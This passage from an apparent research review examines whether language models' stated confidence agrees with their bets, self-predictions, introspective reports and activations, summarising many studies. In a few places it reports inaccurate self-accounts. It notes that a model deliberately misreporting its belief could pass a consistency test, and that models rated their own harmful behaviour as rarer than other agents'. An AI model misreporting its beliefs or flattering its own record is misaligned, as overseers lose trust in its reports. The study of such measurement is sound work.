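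On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were compatible with the right order but didn't clearly show it, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. Even passing both tests would show only that the model's behaviour matches that of some rational agent with the stated belief. The researchers note that a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its belief could also pass.

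### One belief behind sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make the strongest case that stated probabilities and bets measure the same thing. They treat a model's belief as hidden and every response, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of it. They test whether one hidden number per case can predict all of the model's responses.

Models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to decide whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. In three, it gave the likelihood of the event as a number, a verbal rating or a choice between ranges. In another, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

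The other 12 were decisions with matched thresholds. A model might be told that it should screen if the chance of disease is at least 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Under the threshold rule for bets, the right choice is the same in all three. Smolin and Wilder used four such sets of three, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

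Their statistical model links each decision to the hidden belief z by

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z.

Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. If β is 2 and α is 2.77, the model acts about 17% of the time at a belief of 10%, half the time at 20%, and about 75% of the time at 30%.

After fitting these values, Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief in new cases from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the answers to the likelihood questions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. Concordance was 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models. The predictions also remained accurate for a kind of prompt or a domain that was not used to fit the statistical model.

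A second hidden number per case didn't improve the predictions, which suggests that bets had no large method effect of their own, such as extra reluctance to bet on certain patients. When Smolin and Wilder predicted one bet, they could use the model's responses to the other bets, so a second number should have improved the predictions if such an effect were large.

For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other responses achieved together. For weaker models, it did much worse.

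Weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold. A weaker model may therefore rank cases by a single belief and still state a number that contradicts its bets. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots, came closest to the instructed thresholds in every framing.

These results look so much better than Pal's because the best models here are much newer and no market price complicates the bets. Smolin and Wilder also asked models to reason before every response, so a capable model could estimate a probability each time and compare it with the threshold. That makes the agreement less surprising, though the model still has to reach a similar estimate in each context. In a follow-up with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half the variation in the probabilities stated for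 a single case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write. Comparing responses from separate contexts therefore makes a model look less coherent than it is within one line of reasoning.

The agreement may also be weak evidence of how the model weighs the facts it is given. The description of each kidney patient includes about a dozen facts, such as age and blood pressure. A model that judged patients only by age would rank them in the same order in every format and get a high concordance. Campbell and Fiske would have asked for a second trait, such as diabetes. The researchers could ask about both diseases in the same patients, then check whether the stated probability of kidney disease predicts bets on kidney disease better than bets on diabetes.

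### Stated beliefs and switch points

Concordance measures whether two methods put cases in the same order. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the actual numbers in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes/no features and asked for the probability that a new case would have a positive outcome. In separate prompts, the models decided whether to label the case positive under nine pairs of costs. The costs set the probability above which a positive label was the better choice, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The threshold at which each model changed its decision could then be compared with the probability it stated.

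A consistent model's choices have a single switch point. The table shows how often this happened:

| Model | No features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

Even Qwen's 44.5% is far above chance. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine coin flips, only 10, or about 2%, give a consistent pattern.

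Sun and colleagues compared the switch point with the stated belief in cases where there was a single switch point. The two were close for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and further apart for Llama and Qwen. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they should, because it leaves out every case in which their choices were inconsistent. For Qwen with five features, more than half of the cases were left out.

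Sun and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.5's mistakes came from a different belief or from poor use of the belief it stated. They gave the model its own stated probability and the costs, without the original data, and asked for a decision. With reasoning, its choices matched the stated probability 100% of the time, up from 98.4% when it had to judge the data again. Those few earlier mismatches probably came from small changes in its estimate. Without reasoning, its choices matched 87.7% of the time with the probability supplied and 87.0% without it, so the model seems to have trouble applying the costs in this setting, whatever its belief.

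### Bets on the model's own success

The best evidence for agreement therefore concerns patients, games, experiments and tables of data, not a model's belief that its own answer is right. In all these tasks the prompt contains the relevant evidence, so the model can reread it each time. When a model judges its own answer to a factual question, much of its evidence is what it learned in training, and it may have no text to check the answer against.

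Results for models' own answers are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering under severe penalties even when their stated confidence implied they should abstain. Kumaran found a decision-truth gap, in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) comes closest to having models bet on their own ability. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row to solve programming tasks. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed. For each contract, the model saw the results of earlier ones, estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting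 every contract would earn nothing on average.

Every model overestimated its chances but made roughly rational decisions given its estimates. These results clearly illustrate the distinction that *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) draws between acting in line with a stated probability and being well calibrated. So agreement between a model's stated confidence and its bets doesn't show that either is accurate.

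The agreement is also weaker evidence than in Smolin and Wilder's study. To judge whether each model's decisions were rational, Barkan and colleagues fitted a curve to them that describes how much the model values gains and losses. Fitting this curve can hide some disagreement between the model's estimates and its choices. The models also predicted their success before seeing any solution, so the result may not apply to confidence in a finished answer.

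Some models learned to decline more contracts after failures, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 ended up accepting about half. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. The same beliefs could produce both changes. For example, if a model's estimates are spread evenly between 70% and 80% and it accepts any contract above 70%, lowering every estimate by five points will make it decline half the contracts.

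The "bets" in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) are closer to stated confidence. Models debated policy questions and, after each speech, placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on winning. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of the bets as dollar amounts but interpreted them as probabilities. Under the logarithmic goal in Pal's study, someone who stakes $75 of $100 at even odds believes they have an 87.5% chance of winning, but Prasad and Nguyen would record that bet as 75%.

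The bets still show overconfidence when read as probabilities. Models that debated copies of themselves started at an average of 64.1% and finished at 75.2%, although the two sides' chances have to add up to 100%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. These results measure stated confidence labeled as bets, so they don't show whether stated confidence agrees with real choices between payoffs.

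Smolin and Wilder's prompts would work on a model's own answers with few changes. Also asking the model about another model's answers, as in the trait-by-method matrix, would show whether any agreement between the methods is specific to the model's judgement of itself.

### Risk aversion and low confidence

Suppose a model states a 70% chance of completing one of Barkan's contracts but declines to risk $1 to win $1. It may actually believe that its chance is below 50%. Or it may believe the 70% but count a loss three times as heavily as an equal gain, so it would need a 75% chance, rather than 50%, to accept. Its choices on these contracts can't show which explanation is right. Barkan and colleagues interpret the large fall in acceptances as risk aversion, which is plausible but assumes that the stated probabilities match what the models believe.

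Smolin and Wilder leave the question open for their own framing effects, noting that risk aversion could justify a higher threshold for bets. A constant aversion to risk doesn't affect rank correlations within one model, but it makes a more risk-averse model look less confident when models are compared.

A simple control offers the same payoffs on an event with a known chance. Suppose the model declines an even bet on an answer it says is 70% likely to be correct, but accepts an even bet on drawing a red ball from an urn where 70 of 100 balls are red. Risk aversion can't explain that difference, so the stated 70% is probably too high. If the model declines both bets, risk aversion is the better explanation. Pal's coin toss and the test in which GPT-5.5 received its own probability are partial versions of this control, but neither involved a bet on the model's own answer.

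### Whether fictional stakes motivate a model

Economists usually pay people according to their choices, so that careless or dishonest answers cost them money, but a language model can't spend money. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids assuming particular payoffs, partly because it is hard to offer a model credible incentives.

Many betting tests, though, only require the model to treat the payoffs as instructions and work out which choice they favour, whether or not it wants the points. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did this perfectly when given the probability, and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly did it across three framings. The models that ignored large changes in the penalties on their own answers did not follow the payoffs in this way. Bets from such models reveal little about their confidence, and researchers can check for this problem beforehand by testing a model on bets with known odds.

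*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* tested a separate question, whether betting a fictional currency, LLMCoin, makes models predict more accurately. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics questions correctly, so the bets weren't about their own knowledge. Their predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. With only nine runs in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

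Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 98.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for bets of up to 1,000 coins. Some of this difference may come from timing. Each model started with a million coins for 150 bets, enough for an average of 6,667 per bet, and could stake more as its winnings grew. Predictions also became more accurate over the four rounds, from 75.3% to 87.2%. The largest bets were therefore probably more common in the later rounds, when the models had learned more about the six models they were judging.

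Telling strong models that a scoring rule will reward honest probabilities also seems to have little effect. In the medical study, adding such a rule changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the same question twice did, while Llama's changed more. The strong models may already have been reporting their best estimates, or they may have ignored the rule.

Rewards during training are the closest thing to a real payoff, because they change the model. Sun and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen3-8B with rewards for accurate probabilities and others with rewards for good decisions. They then measured the avoidable loss from each model's decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about issuing hail warnings, rewarding decisions reduced this loss by 0.184, but the part due to inaccurate stated beliefs fell by only 0.020. The model had learned to make better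 decisions without learning to state much better probabilities.

Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced the loss due to inaccurate beliefs by 0.125, but total loss fell by only 0.024 when the model made its decision in a separate context. Total loss fell by 0.111 when the model could see the probability it had just stated, so the improved belief helped mainly when it was visible. More of the improvement carried over in the task with tables of data, where the loss due to inaccurate beliefs fell by 0.045 and total loss fell by 0.031 in separate contexts. Stated beliefs and decisions in this small model therefore seem to share some information, but even real rewards for accurate probabilities don't reliably improve decisions.

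## Confidence against predictions of the model's own behaviour

Researchers score a model's confidence by whether its answers are correct, and its self-predictions by whether they match what it goes on to do. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with 95% confidence. It can predict its answer perfectly, but its confidence is badly wrong. The reverse can happen if a model gives a different number every time someone asks for the population of a small village. It can't predict which number it will give, but it may correctly give that number a low chance of being right.

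These invented counts show how the two abilities might combine over 100 questions:

| | Judges correctly whether its answer is right | Misjudges whether its answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees its answer | 60 | 15 |
| Doesn't foresee its answer | 15 | 10 |

The two kinds of success correlate weakly, at 0.20, but the same counts can arise without a common ability. Suppose the model has a settled answer to 50 of the questions. It predicts all 50 answers correctly and judges them all to be right, and 45 are. Its answers to the other 50 questions vary. It predicts half of them correctly and judges them all to be wrong, and 30 are. Within each half, whether the model predicts an answer correctly is unrelated to whether it judges that answer correctly. The correlation appears only because both tasks are easier when the model has a settled answer.

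A confidence score can also end up predicting the model's own behaviour. On unfamiliar topics, the scores that Yax and colleagues trained mostly predicted how firmly the model would stick to one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

### Ackerman's two games

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested both abilities in the same models without asking them to describe themselves. The tests are games based on experiments in which animals can skip a hard trial or must prepare for something they will need later. The models first took a baseline test of science and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

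The Delegate Game shows the model how a teammate did on earlier questions. For each new question, the model either answers or hands the question to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's right answers. A model with self-knowledge should hand over the questions it got wrong at baseline. But a model could also hand over questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

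Many of the 17 models still delegated partly according to their own ability, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, and few models showed a clear effect on all four question sets. Baseline uncertainty, computed from token probabilities, predicted the decision better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 at most. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. A poor team score doesn't always mean poor self-knowledge, because some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record.

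Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were that they knew each answer. In most cases, this stated confidence followed the surface features more closely, and baseline uncertainty less closely, than the delegation decisions did.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a baseline question again, without its earlier answer. The prompt says that the earlier answer was wrong, which may be untrue, and tells the model to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said.

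Models change some answers whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which says that the earlier answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. The score is

(change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") / (1 − change rate when told "lost").

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its score is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. The highest score any model achieved was about 0.5.

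A model could also raise its score without predicting its own answer, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that provided token probabilities. A model that predicts its answer should still beat chance on questions it first got wrong, it should often switch to the option it ranked second at baseline, and its choices shouldn't become more random.

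An interim report on the games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, names the models that did well at delegating. The table combines its results with the later paper's checks on the Second Chance Game, which used two multiple-choice sets:

| Model | Delegate Game | Second Chance Game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Clear effect on all four sets | Passed every check on both sets |
| GPT-4.1 | Weaker than GPT-4o | Passed every check on both sets |
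| Grok 3 | Clear effect on all four sets | Choices became more random on both sets |
| DeepSeek V3 | Clear effect on all four sets | No extra changes on science; may have picked implausible options on facts |

GPT-4o mini also passed every check in the Second Chance Game. Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from assessing confidence, and a rarer one. The results support this, since GPT-4.1 did well in only one game while Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 did better in the other. But the pattern comes from a few models with low scores, and noise could account for some of it. The token probabilities needed for the full set of checks weren't available for most of the Claude models, which were among the best at delegating.

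One result also casts doubt on what the Second Chance Game measures. Every model that Ackerman could check was more likely to change an answer when its baseline uncertainty was high, whereas a model that can foresee its answers should find it easiest to avoid those it is surest to give. The models may have foreseen their confident answers but been unwilling to change them, especially when the prompt wrongly labelled them as mistakes. They may instead have foreseen little and changed whichever answers were easiest to change. Models also tended to delegate more when they were uncertain, so they probably tend to delegate the same questions on which they change their answers, even if success in one game doesn't imply success in the other.

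### The missing comparison

None of the studies cited in this section correlates self-prediction with stated confidence on the same questions. Ackerman's games share questions, but their results are compared by model rather than by question.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) comes close to comparing confidence with predictions of behaviour. Its benchmark has nine tasks, including predicting an answer in full, estimating the chance of getting a question right, and predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. It scores each task by how much the model improves on a simple rule, such as always predicting its most common behaviour.

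The 18 models ranked differently on different tasks, and the rankings didn't simply follow general ability. In one example, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer to a school mathematics problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the sentence would make no difference. The differences in ranking between tasks are evidence against a single self-knowledge ability, but Zeng and colleagues score the tasks separately, so they don't show whether a model's forecasts and its confidence vary together.

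*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that scores on its self-knowledge task did not correlate with scores on any of its other tasks, which concerned the knowledge of other agents. The lack of correlation is weak evidence, at least for models that answered without reasoning, because none of them scored notably above chance on the self-knowledge task, and scores at chance can't correlate with anything.

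The missing test is simple. A researcher would sample ten answers to each question and find the most common one. In separate contexts, the model would then estimate how many of ten replies would give that answer and how likely the answer is to be correct. If these are different abilities, the first estimate should better predict the observed count, and the second should better predict correctness. Questions on which the model repeats the same mistake would be the most informative, because the model should forecast ten out of ten but state low confidence. If it gives high numbers for both, it may only be reporting how consistently it gives that answer.

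### Whether models predict themselves better than others do

A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without privileged access to itself. For example, it could use the fact that AI assistants usually refuse to help build bombs to predict that it will refuse too. To test for privileged access, researchers compare the model's predictions with those of an outsider that has the same information.

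Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that the first model used information that was not in the records.

Similarity between models offers another explanation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald compared what models said about grammar with the probabilities they gave to strings of words. According to the summary in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the match between the two across 21 models came from overall similarity between models. A model's reports matched the probabilities of a very similar model about as well as they matched its own.

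The same explanation could apply to Binder's result. Suppose that after training, model A correctly predicts its own answers 50% of the time and model B correctly predicts A's answers 40% of the time. A may have used introspection, or it may have done better because it already behaved like A before the training. Training a close relative of A on the same records would help distinguish these explanations. If the relative also reached 50%, A's advantage would probably come from similarity.

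Song's team tested models without special training, so their result doesn't rule out an ability that appears after training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the study found no evidence of privileged access in these two small models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models on its own benchmark, although the ability didn't carry over easily between tasks or models.

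### Reporting the temperature setting

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) examines an example of introspection proposed by Comşa and Shanahan. They asked a model to write a sentence about elephants, then say whether its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. They counted a correct report as introspection if the setting caused it. Song and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less.

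GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models were asked to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so their reports seemed to be based on the style of the text.

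In a second experiment, models judged whether sentences written by themselves or by other models had been generated at a low or high temperature. No model judged its own temperature better than other models did, and accuracy was no better than chance.

This result is good evidence against treating temperature reports as introspection, but it is not much evidence about confidence. Software applies the temperature after the model has computed its token probabilities, so the setting may leave no trace inside the model except through the words it has already written. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that a signal for confidence is present inside Gemma before anyone asks it for a rating.

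### Generic descriptions of AI assistants

*Strangers to Themselves* tested self-prediction on a larger scale, with 12 models and nine benchmarks of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. For example, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each exam subject. They then correlated various forecasts with the measured rates:

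| Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

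More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself worked no better than asking about AI agents in general. Forecasts made with the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models'. The frontier models' forecasts were no more specific to themselves.

A null result like this means little if all models behave alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model:

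model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation possible given the noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 0.44. It was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a policy. The models had plenty to know about themselves on those policy tests, but even with the exact questions their self-predictions correlated with behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22. These tests involve long interactions of which the model saw only the start, so they would be hard for any forecaster.

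The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. The models gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour, much as Binder's team had done. Self-prediction improved on the kind of behaviour covered by the training, but not on other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

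These results don't refute Binder's, because Binder's models predicted properties of single responses, while these models predicted how often they would do something across many situations. A model might compute something about its next answer when it reads a question, but have no stored record of how often it gives in to users.

### Explanations that help others predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging evidence with a different test. A model makes a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts the first model's decision about a slightly different patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. If the explanation describes how the first model decides, it should make the prediction more accurate.

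Mayne and colleagues measure the gain as the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, each model's average gain was between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, whichever model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations still gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

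The difference is consistent, but explanations from other families provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Reasoning models could also have drawn on a reasoning trace that the other models didn't see, although the Gemma models, which don't reason first, also had an advantage, of 1.7 points. A bigger problem is that the replacement explanations always came from a different family. Under Song's similarity argument, the comparison should be with a closely related model, which might have written an equally helpful explanation. The result therefore shows that self-explanations contain some information specific to a model or its family, but it is weaker evidence that the model got this information through privileged access.

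In an initial experiment, Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations tended to help more on cases where the model stated higher confidence. This could mean that a model's stated confidence reflects how well it understands its own decisions. But clear-cut cases might also lead to both more helpful explanations and higher confidence, so the correlation needs a control for how consistently the model decides each case.

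### Reports of internal states

A self-prediction is about behaviour, which outsiders can observe. Some researchers instead ask models to report on their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines two kinds of evidence that models can do this.

In experiments by other teams, models saw examples labelled according to their own activations, then predicted the labels of new examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, as represented before the model processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. In one test with three possible labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and a classifier 50%. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. The models in the original experiments could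 therefore have succeeded by reading the text, without any knowledge of their own activations.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher changes the model's activations directly and leaves the text alone. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which an outside reader could have inferred the concept.

Singh and colleagues accept that this test requires access to internal states, but question what the models detect. An injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model could report an injection whenever it detects anything unusual. To check, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. When the models were also given the option of answering that the text had manipulated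 them, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the related argument that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept behind it.

These criticisms rest on experiments with open models, since researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude. Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as a general sense that something is odd. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply, and Claude later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, Claude called the word intentional, even though the injection had made the model's state more unusual. Claude seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations.

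Asking a model for a numeric rating of its internal state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During 800 conversations, they asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9, and they read the probes before and after the question.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. When the two had a clear positive relation, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating on average, compared with 13.6% when the probe was read after the question. Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by about three standard deviations, as did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply.

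The ratings depended on the model's activations, because steering along a probe's direction shifted the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But they failed a test of discriminant validity, because a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when random matching would give about 8. A finer test found that ratings were slightly more strongly related to the right probe than to the others. The model's ratings of itself were also related to its ratings of the user almost as strongly as to its ratings of "the assistant".

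A stated confidence is also a numeric self-report, so it could have the same faults. The evidence from Gemma 3 27B is more favourable, since changing activations from before the confidence request changed the confidence the model later stated. Researchers could test whether the request also disturbs the signal by reading a confidence probe before and after the request, as Martorell and Bianchi did for wellbeing. They could also check whether the stated number follows the confidence probe more closely than probes for other states.

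## Testing whether the measures are about the model or about the question

Suppose a model states low confidence, gives inconsistent answers across repeated samples and declines bets on every question about medieval tax law, but does the opposite on every question about capital cities. The three methods agree and predict the model's mistakes fairly well, but anyone could have guessed which questions would be harder. The scores would look the same if the model had no information about itself and judged only how hard each question looks.

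A researcher can test whether a measure is about the model or the question by comparing the model's scores with those of a classifier that sees only the question, with the question's average difficulty for other models, and with another model's confidence. The researcher can also show the model the same answer and attribute it to someone else.

### A classifier that sees only the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turned each question into a list of numbers using a network with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. From those numbers alone, a classifier predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

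The topic of a question often indicates whether Llama's answer will be marked correct, because Llama does much better on some subjects than others. The type of question does too, since a guess is right half the time when there are two options. Faulty grading can also make the result easier to predict. If a dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as a mistake, and the classifier can learn that answers to such questions are usually marked wrong.

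On one dataset, a probe that read Llama's activations had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the text-only classifier. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects left out of training, the probe fell to 0.70 and the classifier to 0.58. Much of the probe's original score had come from the question's subject, but its lead over the classifier doubled. But in the Qwen2.5 models described earlier, a classifier given only the question's words matched the probe in half the usable cases.

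The lead is only a rough estimate of self-knowledge, because a larger text-only classifier might find cues that this one missed. The classifier was also trained on Llama's results, so it could learn that Llama does badly on a subject that other models do well on. If a model's confidence does no better than such a classifier, the model doesn't need access to its internal state to produce that confidence, though the confidence could still be partly about that model.

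### Average difficulty for other models

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured a question's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. They left out the model under test so that its own mistakes wouldn't count towards the difficulty. If six of the seven other models fail, for example, the difficulty is 6/7, or 0.86.

They used 500 questions from each of two sets of competition mathematics. The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty, over all questions and over those the tested model got right:

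| Signal | All questions | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across seven rewordings | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Length of the solution | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Average uncertainty over each next token | 0.25 | 0.14 |

For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the models got wrong. On seven equivalent versions, it gave the right option twice, a wrong one three times and no readable answer twice.

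Sampling and rewording therefore pick up difficulty that models share. But the right-hand column doesn't fully separate this from self-knowledge, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. If it had only a 40% chance of answering correctly, its inconsistency accurately reflected its own uncertainty. The measure of difficulty also depends on which models are used to calculate it. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set but only 0.52 on the other.

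A model's difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for measured difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the easier tasks barely tracked whether they succeeded.

Once researchers have a difficulty score, they can test whether the model's confidence helps predict its correctness beyond what difficulty alone predicts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran this test on a model's activations early in its reasoning. The activations added little to the difficulty score when comparing different questions, but they did separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

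### Another model's predictions

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly. Given only the question, Llama was right about itself 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done just as well. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about whether Llama has self-knowledge.

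When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers, which helps it check an answer whichever model wrote it.

Their more informative result comes from a small model that they trained on the records of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors each trained on a single model's record, so much of what predicts one model's mistakes can be learned from the mistakes of others.

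### Yes/no confidence from twenty models

Moran and Whiting compared the confidence of 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, competition mathematics, olympiad mathematics and scientific coding, with 421 to 1,000 questions each. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it to say yes or no whether it could answer correctly without some form of help, such as a reference passage or a worked solution. On every benchmark except the legal one, they also told the model that it had succeeded with the help and asked whether it could have done so without it.

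They looked for what they call individuated metacognition, a model's ability to judge its own chances of answering a particular question correctly, without attempting it, in a way that goes beyond what all models can tell.

In a factor analysis of the models' advance judgements, a shared factor accounted for 55% of the variance on general knowledge, 48% on academic subjects and 36% on legal contracts. Moran and Whiting conclude that models share one scale of difficulty on these factual benchmarks and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. The legal results fit this description less well, because a second factor accounted for another 31% of the variance. Moran and Whiting think such second factors are partly an artefact of models that answer yes, or no, to nearly everything.

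Pairwise calibration tests whether the remaining differences between models mean anything by checking whether the more confident of two models does better. For each question, the researcher subtracts model B's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from model A's, and B's correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from A's. Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation between these two differences, measured with Kendall's tau-b, which allows for ties.

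Suppose models A and B give the same judgement and get the same result on 80 of 100 questions. On each of the other 20, only one model says yes and only one is right. Each model says yes on ten of these. If the model that says yes is right on 14 of the 20 and wrong on 6, tau is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.40.

The real averages were far lower, at 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on competition mathematics. In the example, a tau of 0.037 would mean that the more confident model was right on about 52% of the disputed questions.

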